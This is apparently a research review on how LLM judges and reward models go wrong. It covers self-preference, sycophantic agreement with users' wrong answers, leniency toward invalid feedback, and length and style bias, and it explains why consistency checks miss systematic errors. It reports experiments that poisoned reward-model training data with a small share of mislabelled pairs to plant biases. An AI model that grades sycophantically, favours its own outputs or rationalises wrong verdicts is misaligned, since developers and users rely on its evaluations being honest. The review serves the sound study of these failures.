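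A model's bias can be very different from how often it votes for itself. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, and its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above just 18.8% of competitors and would seem not to favor itself by that measure, but it still placed its answers slightly higher than the other judges did.

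Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so any one judge might be right about its own answer when the other seven are wrong. But the eight judges can't all be right about their own answers, because the correct ranks of eight answers must average 4.5, and the reported win rates imply that the judges ranked their own answers 3.4 on average, about one place too high. Some of the preference must therefore be an error, though these averages don't show which judges are responsible.

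These results conflict less than they seem. Roytburg and colleagues show that raw self-voting rates exaggerate self-preference, because many votes are deserved or come from judges that would misjudge another model's answer just as often. The comparisons between judges still find a systematic effect, and its size depends heavily on the model.

### Familiar style

Judges can favour their own answers without being told who wrote them. Ansari and colleagues hid the models' names in their main test. Revealing them on 200 questions slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 places. This suggests that the judges were responding to something in the text.

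Judges may prefer answers from their own model family because that text is more predictable to them. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that each judge assigned to the tokens at the start of every answer. The typical probability was about 50% per token for answers from the judge's own family and 25% for other answers. When they controlled for this difference, the estimated family preference fell by 61%. Predictability may therefore explain much of the preference, but this association doesn't prove that predictable text causes higher ratings.

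Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to the styles of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers and calculated how predictable each one was to ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so for each language model they subtracted the median predictability across the other nine. The difference is high when an answer is unusually predictable to that one model. They then correlated this difference with each reward model's scores.

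The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some were much larger. All five reward models most favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Even Skywork-Llama-8B, which was built from Llama 3.1 8B, gave scores that correlated more with Qwen's style (0.25) than with Llama's (0.19). Reward models may therefore pick up a preference for a style from their training data, whichever model they were built from. These correlations have the same weakness as those for length, because text that resembles Qwen2.5's may be better than text that resembles an older model's.

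Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a preference for style can come from training data. They added pairs in which an answer in bold type, or formatted as a list, was wrongly marked as better than the plain version. These pairs made up only 2.1% of the data, but the resulting reward model preferred bold answers in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. When they removed the pairs and trained again, the figures were 49.0% and 52.5%. A small share of wrong labels was enough to create a strong and stable preference, which can pass the standard checks for the same reasons as a preference for length.

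### Agreement with the user

A grader is sycophantic when it gives an answer extra credit for agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding a suggestion to multiple-choice questions, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, so ignorance could not explain a switch to the user's wrong answer.

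When the user was wrong, the five reward models chose the user's answer in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. DeBERTa's figure probably isn't all sycophancy. When the user was right, it chose the user's answer only 60% of the time, even though it had already answered those questions correctly, so its answers may have been unstable enough for almost any added sentence to change them. The evidence of sycophancy is clearer for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which agreed with 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58.3% of incorrect ones.

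Training data can produce this bias too. Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." at the start of some training answers, then tested reward models on pairs in which the worse answer began with that phrase.

In the most heavily altered dataset, four in five training pairs had the phrase in one of their two answers. When it appeared in the preferred answer 70% of the time, the reward model was 86.4% accurate on ordinary pairs and 79.7% accurate when the worse answer contained the phrase. When it appeared in the preferred answer 30% of the time, the model was 82.3% accurate on ordinary pairs and 90.7% accurate when the worse answer contained the phrase. The model had learned to treat the phrase as a sign of quality in the first case and of poor quality in the second.

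None of the five standard checks varies the user's opinion, so a sycophantic grader can pass them all. Asking the same question with and without the opinion, as Fein and colleagues do in their test, would expose a contradiction, but a developer would first have to suspect this bias.

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models from the inside. To find a direction associated with length, for example, they recorded a model's internal activations for verbose and concise correct answers, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. If p is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation for a new answer, the repair replaces h with

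h − (p · h)p

This removes the part of h that lies along p. The model then calculates its score as usual.

The repair greatly reduced length bias in most of the models. DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose correct answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy with concise ones, while AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. The repair also nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging, which had lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. Some models' preference for options in particular positions in a list also weakened.

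The repair could not reduce sycophancy without also reducing useful deference. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, it also lowered agreement with users who were right, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to style as resistant to this kind of repair, but their evidence for this is weaker. They trained a simple classifier to detect the style signal in the models' activations, removed the direction it used and trained another. In four of the five models, the second classifier performed only slightly better than chance, much as it did for several biases they consider repairable.

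### Leniency

A lenient grader accepts answers it should reject. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this with 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Language models wrote feedback on the programs, and human experts marked each piece of feedback from six of these models as valid or invalid. Fourteen models then judged the same feedback. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

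High overall accuracy can hide this failure because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would be right 90.7% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. By the same calculation, its accuracy would be about 82%, so a developer who chose a judge by accuracy alone would reject it.

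Leniency also makes models look more alike. If a share g of a model's outputs are valid, the judge's expected pass rate is

pass rate = g × (share of valid outputs accepted) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid outputs accepted)

If a grader passes 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, a model whose outputs are 92.5% valid gets a pass rate of 94.4%, and one whose outputs are 50% valid gets 85.5%. A real difference of 42.5 points shrinks to about 9.

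Jain and colleagues call this pattern agreeableness, but their experiment doesn't establish its cause. One plausible explanation is that a judge accepts feedback unless it finds a problem, and finding one takes work. The judge has to work out what the student's code does, what the student intended and whether the proposed fix would help. The study covers only one task and models released by mid-2025, so its figures may not carry over to newer judges or other kinds of work.

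A lenient judge can look reliable when a developer repeats or rewords the prompt. Even a judge that accepted 94% of outputs at random would repeat its verdict 89% of the time. Swapping the order of answers and looking for cycles in the judge's preferences don't apply when it assesses each output separately. If a judge adds the same amount to every score, an inconsistency can appear only near the top of the scale, where two answers of different quality may both receive full marks.

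## Why can consistency checks not see these biases?

Suppose a grader judges quality perfectly but then adds one point for every 100 words. It scores three answers to the same question:

| Answer | Deserved score | Length | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 100 words | 8 |
| B | 6 | 300 words | 9 |
| C | 5 | 450 words | 9.5 |

The grader ranks C first and A last, the reverse of the correct order, so all three of its pairwise choices are wrong. It still passes all five standard checks. Repeating the prompt, swapping the answers and rewording the instruction don't change the answers' lengths, so the scores stay the same. There is no cycle, because C beats B, B beats A and C beats A. The answer with the higher score also wins every comparison.

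An unbiased but very noisy grader might pick the better answer in any pair 80% of the time, with each verdict independent of the others. Its three verdicts on A, B and C form a cycle if it gets only the comparison of A with C wrong (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%) or only that comparison right (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%). It produces cycles on 16% of triples, about twice the highest rate that Xu and colleagues measured for GPT-4-Turbo. If it judges the same pair twice, its verdicts match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

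A developer who looked only at consistency would choose the first grader, which gets every pair wrong, over the second, which gets 80% right. Taking the majority of five verdicts on each pair raises the noisy grader's accuracy to 94%, but it doesn't help the biased grader, which gives the same wrong verdict each time.

This example is deliberately extreme, because the worst answer is also the longest. If all three answers had the same length, the biased grader would rank them perfectly. It would be 100% consistent in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from its consistency which case applies.

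A grader's contradictions set a minimum on its error rate. The noisy grader contradicts itself on 32% of pairs when the answers swap places, so at least 16% of its verdicts must be wrong. That is close to its true error rate of 20%. The biased grader never contradicts itself, so its minimum is zero, even though all of its verdicts are wrong.

### Any single score gives consistent choices

The biased grader passes consistency checks because it gives each answer a single score and always prefers the answer with the higher score. Let s(x) be the score of answer x. The grader prefers x to y whenever s(x) is greater than s(y), regardless of which answer came first in the prompt. If s(x) is greater than s(y) and s(y) is greater than s(z), then s(x) is greater than s(z), so the grader's preferences can't form a cycle.

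This proof holds whether s measures quality, length or the number of commas. It holds even if s is a random number, as long as the grader assigned it once and kept it.

Reward models work this way. Developers usually train them with the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r(x) is the reward for answer x, the model assumes that

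P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the choices in the data as closely as possible. In the table, r(B) − r(A) = 1, so B would have a 73% probability of beating A.

The formula is easier to work with as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that x wins divided by the probability that it loses. The log-odds are simply r(x) − r(y). Swapping x and y only reverses the sign, so the order of the answers makes no difference. Around any cycle, the log-odds cancel:

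(r(x) − r(y)) + (r(y) − r(z)) + (r(z) − r(x)) = 0

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proved that the converse also holds. If the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle, some set of scores reproduces them exactly. Xing then showed what kind of bias fits such scores. Suppose R(x) is the reward an answer deserves after careful thought, β is how strongly the rater responds to it, and b(x) is the extra appeal of a familiar format or a concise style. The scores

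r(x) = βR(x) + b(x)

then fit the choices perfectly, although they reverse the correct order whenever the difference in b outweighs the difference in βR. The three-answer example is a case of this, with β = 1 and b equal to the length in hundreds of words.

Researchers who model human preferences have long treated this built-in transitivity as a limitation. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that reward models cannot express non-transitive preferences, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead represents each answer by several numbers, which allows cycles. A single score per answer also leaves out information. Fang and colleagues count 190 pairwise probabilities among 20 answers, which Bradley–Terry describes with only 19 free numbers.

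Human preference data seem to contain some cycles. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where each model had a single true score and only chance produced cycles (p = 0.008). Part of the excess may come from pooling different people and questions. A reward model trained on these votes would be perfectly transitive whatever the cause of the excess, because it cannot reproduce the cyclic part.

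Forcing inconsistent choices into one score can even create an error that the choices did not contain. In an example from Xing, A is the best answer, B is second and C is last. People notice some differences more easily than others, so they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right on every pair. But with 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128. Bradley–Terry ranks answers by total wins when every pair has the same number of comparisons, so it puts B first.

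Many LLM judges also score answers one at a time. In their work on judgment distributions, Wang and colleagues note that a judge's choices are transitive when they are based on each answer's mean or most likely score, while direct comparisons can form cycles. Switching from comparisons to these scores therefore removes the cycles, whether or not the judgments improve.

### Two worlds with the same verdicts

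A simple argument shows that a developer could not detect length bias even by collecting far more verdicts and analysing them with statistics that go beyond the five checks.

The same grader could score the same three answers in two hypothetical worlds. In the first, extra words are padding, the answers deserve 7, 6 and 5, and the grader is badly biased. In the second, every 100 words add useful detail worth one point, the answers deserve 8, 9 and 9.5, and the grader is perfect. The grader returns the same verdicts in both worlds, however often the developer repeats, swaps or rewords the prompts.

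Any method that detects bias from the verdicts alone receives the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same output. That output is wrong in the second world if it reports a bias, and wrong in the first if it reports none. Estimates of the bias's size also fail, because the true bias is one point per 100 words in the first world and zero in the second. Any single estimate must be off by at least half a point per 100 words in one of them.

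*The Verification Tax* (2026) uses this kind of argument for calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It describes two cases that look identical without labels, so any label-free estimate of calibration error must be far off in at least one of them. This also applies to LLM judges assessing another model's calibration without knowing the right answers. A related theorem applies to contrast-consistent search, a method of searching for a model's knowledge by requiring consistent answers to a statement and its negation.

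*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* turns the argument into algebra for a method that developers actually use. They fit a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for length, and hope to separate the judge's view of quality from its taste for long answers. If θ is quality, x is length, c is the strength of the length preference and k is the advantage of appearing first, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b are

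θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + k

For any number d, we can add d times its length to each answer's quality and subtract d from c without changing the probability of any verdict. The quality terms change by d(xₐ − x_b) and the length term changes by −d(xₐ − x_b), so the changes cancel. The verdicts therefore determine each answer's apparent quality, θ + cx, but not θ and c separately. Position bias doesn't have this problem because each pair appears in both orders, which lets the verdicts determine k.

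The paper also confirmed this on real verdicts, using comparisons from four open models on 48 sets of answers, with up to 6,320 comparisons in a set. For each set, it fixed the length preference c at different values, re-estimated the quality of every answer, and recorded how well the statistical model fitted the verdicts. The fit was the same to four decimal places at every value. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but gave no more information about c.

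Software for this kind of model still returns a single estimate of the bias, because the method assumes that quality is unrelated to length. On test sets designed to make this true, correcting for the estimated bias raised the share of the five best answers that Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts identified from 50% to 82%. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered the share of top summaries identified from 52% to 43%. Quality is therefore unrelated to length in some tasks and related to it in others, and a developer needs to know something about the task to tell which case applies.

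Xing's analysis extends the problem to biases nobody has thought of. Take any set of verdict probabilities and any ranking of the answers. If the bias on each pair can take any value, we can always choose the biases so that this ranking is the true one and the verdicts come out as observed. For two answers x and y with observed log-odds ℓ, the necessary bias is

bias = ℓ − β(R(x) − R(y))

This result is weaker in practice than the one about length, because it allows a separate, arbitrary bias for every pair. But it means that verdicts are evidence about quality only if we assume something about what the bias can look like.

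The same ambiguity affects noisy verdicts. Suppose a judge prefers one answer to another 55% of the time. The answers might deserve scores of 5.2 and 5.0, and the judge notices the difference fully (β = 1). Or they might deserve 9 and 5, and the judge hardly notices the difference (β = 0.05). The log-odds are 0.2 in both cases. Xing calls the first comparison hard because close and the second hard because hidden, and argues that subtle safety problems are often of the hidden kind. An unstable verdict therefore doesn't show that two answers are about equally good.

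### Agreement alone does not prove correctness

Many checks produce an agreement score, the share of repeated verdicts that match the most common one. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) studied what this score measures, using models that answer questions about charts. They drew each chart in eight styles, with different colours, fonts and plotting software, and asked the same question about each version. Every version showed the same data, so the correct answer stayed the same.

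If P(a) is the probability that a model gives answer a, then as the number of drawings grows, the agreement score approaches

the largest value of P(a)

The expression for agreement doesn't include the correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 1. A model that is right 60% of the time and otherwise gives a variety of wrong answers scores only 0.6.

High agreement can still prove that an answer is correct if the model's errors are spread out enough. Let L be the total probability of all wrong answers divided by the probability of the most likely wrong answer. No wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L, so agreement above 1/L proves that the answer is right. If errors are spread evenly over four wrong answers, L is 4 and agreement above 25% is enough.

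This is little help with pairwise grading. When a judge must choose between two answers, only one wrong verdict is possible, so L is always 1 and no level of agreement proves anything. Questions about charts allow more wrong answers, but Khanbayov and Kurban found that errors still clustered on a few of them. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50 for the three models they tested, which would put the threshold at roughly 67% to 75%. Estimating L also requires knowing the correct answers to at least some similar set of questions.

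### When an edit exposes an error

Redrawing a chart should leave the answer unchanged. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) also considered edits that should change the answer in a known way. For example, if every value in a chart is tripled, the correct reading of any bar also triples. The tester can triple the model's original answer and compare it with the model's answer for the edited chart, without knowing the correct reading.

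To see which errors this exposes, suppose the correct answer is a, and the model's error turns a correct answer into e(a). The edit changes the correct answer from a to g(a). The test then has three steps:

1. The model reads the original chart and reports e(a).
2. The tester applies the known change to that report and expects g(e(a)).
3. The model reads the edited chart, whose correct answer is g(a), and reports e(g(a)).

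The tester finds a contradiction only if e(g(a)) differs from g(e(a)). The tester therefore misses an error exactly when the error e and the change g commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result.

Suppose a bar's true value is 50. One model doubles every value it reads, and another adds 7. The tester tries two edits, tripling the data and adding 10 to it.

| Model's error | Edit | Expected new answer | Model's new answer | Contradiction? |
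|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles values | Triple the data | 300 | 300 | No |
| Doubles values | Add 10 | 110 | 120 | Yes |
| Adds 7 | Triple the data | 171 | 157 | Yes |
| Adds 7 | Add 10 | 67 | 67 | No |

Each edit misses one of the errors, but together they catch both. Khanbayov and Kurban proved that this works for every error of the form e(a) = ma + n, which multiplies the correct answer by m and then adds n. If the edit multiplies the data by c, the gap between the model's new answer and the expected one is

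(mca + n) − c(ma + n) = n(1 − c)

Since c isn't 1, the gap is zero only if n = 0. If the edit adds d to the data, the gap is

(m(a + d) + n) − (ma + n + d) = d(m − 1)

Since d isn't 0, this gap is zero only if m = 1. If neither edit reveals an error, then m = 1 and n = 0, which means the model makes no error.

The same reasoning explains why redrawing exposes none of these errors. If the correct answer should stay the same, g leaves every number unchanged, so e(g(a)) and g(e(a)) both equal e(a), and every error e commutes with g. Adding more checks of this kind doesn't help, because they all miss the same errors.

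Errors in labels are harder to catch than errors in numbers. Suppose a model always confuses the labels A and B, and a tester swaps those two labels on the chart. If the correct answer was A, the model answered B. After the swap, the correct answer is B and the model answers A. The tester expects the model's answer to change from B to A, so the check misses the error. The tester can catch this error by instead moving every label along by one place (A becomes B, B becomes C, and so on, with the last becoming A). The correct answer is again B and the model again answers A, but the tester now expects C.

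Khanbayov and Kurban counted how many ways of scrambling the labels commute with each edit. Of the 720 ways to scramble six labels, including the one that changes nothing, 48 commute with a swap and only 6 with moving every label along. They then tried both edits on the same 150 six-label charts. The swap exposed 8 of the label errors (5.3%) and moving the labels exposed 66 (44.0%). Moving the labels caught 60 errors that the swap missed, and the swap caught 2 that moving the labels missed.

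The paper presents this eightfold improvement as a match for its theory because 48 is eight times 6, but the match is probably a coincidence. Those numbers count the kinds of error that can go undetected, while the experiment measured how many errors were caught. If every scrambling were equally likely and a test could detect any that didn't commute with the edit, the swap would catch about 93% of errors and moving the labels about 99%, which is far from an eightfold improvement. Detection depends on which errors a model makes, as another theorem in the paper states. A single question also tests only one answer, so an error that affects other labels can escape even if it doesn't commute with the edit. The experiment does support the practical advice to move the labels instead of swapping two of them.

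Their results for other edits fit the theory better. They took 97 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images, had repeated on at least three-quarters of the redrawn charts. Multiplying the data exposed 57 of the 64 errors they tried it on, and adding a constant exposed 48 of 64, while swapping labels exposed 2 of 31. Changing the axis range, which should not change the answer, still exposed 13 of 97, so some of these errors were not perfectly stable. In 28 of the 97 cases, no edit exposed the error.

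The rates varied between models. On InternVL2-8B, the label swap exposed 52.5% of stable errors, far more than the theory's "almost none" suggests. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute this to a different mix of errors. The theory identifies which errors an edit cannot expose, but predicting a detection rate also requires knowing how common those errors are.

### Where the argument stops

The commutation result assumes that a model makes the same error before and after the edit. Position bias violates this assumption because swapping two answers changes the error. The swap therefore exposed the bias in the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, even though, like redrawing a chart, it leaves the correct verdict unchanged.

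A tester could also expose the bias of the grader that adds a point per 100 words by changing an answer's length. Adding 100 words of padding to answer C would raise its score from 9.5 to 10.5 without improving its quality. This exposes the bias only because the tester knows that the new words are padding. In the world where every 100 words add useful detail, a longer answer should score higher.

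A tester can also miss the bias despite knowing how an edit should change the score. Suppose the tester corrects a factual mistake in C without changing its length, and knows that this should raise the score by one point. The grader's score rises from 9.5 to 10.5, as expected, because the length bonus is the same before and after. To expose the bias, the check must vary the feature that the bias responds to, and the tester must know, independently of the grader, how the verdict should change. Tests that compare a concise and a padded version of the same answer meet both conditions.

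This outside knowledge can't come from the text of the edit alone. Chen and colleagues note that changing two words can alter the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. They also proved that how often a grader keeps its verdict after harmless edits doesn't limit how often it changes its verdict after edits that matter. Because the two kinds of edit don't overlap, it is possible to construct a grader with any combination of these two rates.

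The two-worlds argument proves that no label-free method can be right in both worlds, but the two worlds may not be equally likely. If most graders that contradict themselves are less accurate, consistency could still be a useful guide on average. *The Verification Tax* proves that confidence alone cannot reveal calibration error, but it also reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.95 between models' confidence and their accuracy.

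## How much does a grader's consistency say about its accuracy?

Consistency cannot prove that a grader is accurate, but it could still predict accuracy well enough to help a developer choose one. The strongest evidence that it does comes from SAGE, the label-free test by Feng and colleagues. For each question, a judge compares six answers in pairs, judging each of the 15 pairs twice for a total of 30 verdicts. SAGE then measures consistency in two ways. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs whose two verdicts conflict. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking.

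Correct verdicts always fit a single ranking, so a judge's TOV is the minimum number of errors it made. When all six answers came from one strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average TOV of 4.1, so at least 13.6% of its verdicts were wrong.

Feng and colleagues then compared 13 models' scores on SAGE with their error rates on two benchmarks that have gold labels. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. On RewardBench 2, the correlation with the error rate was 0.890 for IPI and 0.879 for TOV. On a part of LLMBar that pairs a correct answer with a superficially appealing wrong one, the correlations were 0.802 and 0.791. The LLMBar result is more impressive because swapping two answers doesn't change how appealing either one looks, yet judges that rarely contradicted themselves when the order changed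 also tended to resist the appealing wrong answers.

IPI and TOV provide largely the same evidence. Every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, so TOV is always at least 15 times IPI, and in practice it is only slightly higher. On answers from six models of unequal ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a minimum possible TOV of 1.08 and an actual TOV of 1.09. Claude 3 Haiku, the least consistent of the 13, had a minimum of 4.19 and an actual TOV of 4.43. SAGE's success as a predictor therefore depends almost entirely on the test that swaps the order of the answers.

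### Why good judges tend to be consistent

A more capable judge makes fewer random mistakes, so it is both more consistent and more accurate. Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. If it judges the same pair twice, its verdicts conflict when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). As e rises from 10% to 30%, the rate of conflict rises from 18% to 42%, so ranking such judges by consistency also ranks them by accuracy.

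Now suppose all the judges also share a bias that makes them pick the wrong answer every time on 20% of pairs. On the other 80%, they make random mistakes as before.

| Random error rate | Conflicts without the bias | Total errors without the bias | Conflicts with the bias | Total errors with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 10% | 14.4% | 28% |
| 20% | 32% | 20% | 25.6% | 36% |
| 30% | 42% | 30% | 33.6% | 44% |

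Ranking the judges by consistency still puts them in the correct order of accuracy, so the correlation with the error rate is 1 in both cases. But the bias has made every judge less accurate and more consistent. A high correlation across judges can therefore help us identify the better ones, but it doesn't establish that any of them is accurate.

The correlation also reveals little about an individual judge. A rank correlation of 0.802 across 13 judges would result if the most consistent judge were only the ninth most accurate and the other 12 were in the same order in both rankings. Feng and colleagues' 13 models also ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and such a wide spread of ability makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Developers often have to choose between judges that are much closer in ability. On both of SAGE's sets of answers, Qwen3 4B, a small open model, was more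 consistent than GPT-5-Chat, but a developer cannot infer from the correlation across all 13 models whether choosing Qwen3 4B would be a mistake.

Comparisons with people are even harder to interpret. On the answers from one strong model, human raters had an IPI of 0.332, worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.250. But Feng and colleagues showed each pair of answers to one person in one order and to a different person in the reverse order, so a conflict could mean that the two people disagreed, even if each would have been consistent on their own.

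### How many errors survive a swap

Some kinds of consistency predict accuracy better than others. In Norman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts more reliably than any other judge, but it was right on only 64.5% of JudgeBench pairs. MiniMax M2.7 repeated its verdicts much less reliably but was right on 86.8%. Consistency when the answers are swapped predicts accuracy better, since the judges that rarely changed their verdicts after a swap were also the most accurate.

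The same data give a rough estimate of how many errors the swap misses. A flip rate of f accounts for an error rate of f/2, so any other errors must come from pairs where the judge picked the wrong answer both times. The table applies this calculation to four judges and shows both kinds of error as a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | Flip rate | Error rate | Errors on pairs that flip | Errors on pairs that do not flip |
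|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5 | 22.7% | 19.6% | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3% | 33.6% | 12.7% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36.7% | 35.5% | 18.4% | 17.1% |

The flip rates of GLM-5 and Llama 3.3 70B are less than 3 points apart, but their error rates differ by 14 points. Most of that difference comes from errors that the swap doesn't reveal. Claude Opus 4.6 makes few errors, but about three-quarters of them remain after the swap. These estimates are approximate because the flip rates and error rates come from separate runs and the calculation assumes that the judge always names a winner.

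Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared repeated scores with human ratings in a small study of two older judges. Each judge scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human ratings, and averaged 23.0 and 9.5 points too high. All the answers came from a tiny GPT-2 model, so the correlations may be low partly because the answers differed little in quality, but that would not explain why the scores were so high.

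A judge's explanation can also agree with its verdict when both are wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that when a judge's verdict conflicted with the human label, its explanation still supported the verdict 65.8% of the time.

### What consistent errors look like

The most detailed studies of consistent errors are of models answering exam questions, where errors are easier to count because the correct answers are undisputed. The error rates in these studies may not carry over to grading.

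Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions, most of them from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant details. For each kind of change, they made three variants and compared the model's answers to them with its answer to the original. They divided the resulting 23,170 observations by whether the model's answer was right and whether its consistency score was at least 0.8.

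| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Sixty percent of the wrong answers were highly consistent, even though the odds of an error were about eight times higher when consistency was low. About 90% of all answers were highly consistent, so even a low error rate among them accounted for most of the errors. Keeping only the highly consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

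Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7% of the highly consistent errors were identical under every variant. This figure probably reveals more about the mix of questions than about the models. Their consistency score for multiple-choice questions is

consistency = 1 − H / log n

where n is the number of answers they compare and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. With one original and three variants, the score is 1 if all four answers match and only 0.59 if one differs. Any multiple-choice error that scores at least 0.8 must therefore be identical throughout. The counts fit this explanation exactly. The three multiple-choice datasets contained 942 highly consistent errors, and 942 is also the number of identical ones. The other 271 match the number from FinQA, a dataset where the model has to calculate a number.

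The same arithmetic weakens another of their arguments. No multiple-choice question can score between 0.59 and 1 for consistency, so raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 could remove almost no observations. They found that the share of observations that were both wrong and highly consistent hardly changed when they raised it, and they conclude that these errors are a structural property of the models. The 60% figure doesn't have this problem, although it counts the same 800 questions many times. The two models also shared more of these errors than chance would produce.

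In the older GPT-4.1 family, the most consistent model was no more accurate than a smaller one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in every comparison, but never above 0.59.

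### Does reasoning make errors more consistent?

Current models often reason at length before they answer, which could reduce errors or make them harder to notice. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that it does both. Two Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself. Each version answered problems from five benchmarks eight times. For every problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, chosen at random, would be the same:

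C = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + … ] / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the number of times each different wrong answer appears. If a model gives five wrong answers, three "12" and two "15", then C = (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4.

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, C rose from 0.297 to 0.487. The increase remained when Althoubi used only problems on which both versions had made at least two errors, so it wasn't simply due to the reasoning version failing on different problems. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems that a model got wrong more than half the time, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%.

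Reasoning made agreement a slightly weaker guide to correctness. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 91.8% of the time with it, so agreement was still a strong signal.

These results apply better to some kinds of grading than others. When a judge must pick one of two answers, only one wrong verdict is possible, so C is always 1 and reasoning cannot raise it. Reasoning could make a judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 give the same wrong score more often, although Althoubi did not test this.

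### When more consistent models make more mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found the opposite relationship to Feng and colleagues. They tested ten models on 491 concepts to see whether each model applied the same concept when producing something and when checking it. For example, a model would rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, then try to answer its own question. They adjusted the scores so that 0 meant chance-level agreement and 1 meant perfect agreement.

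They then measured how often the models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. After they controlled for performance on medical exam questions, models with a consistency score 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This association was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it held only between models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently were not the ones on which it made the most mistakes (p = 0.66). The evidence therefore comes only from comparing ten models, which may differ in many other ways.

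One such difference could be a tendency to say yes. In many of the tests, a model passes if it approves its own output, so a model that approved everything would look highly consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. The association also became much weaker when they left out one test, which measures whether a model produces an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it. Many of the medical mistakes involved similar omissions, such as missing safety warnings. A willingness to accept incomplete work could explain both results, and it would make a grader lenient.

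### Reliability statistics from educational testing

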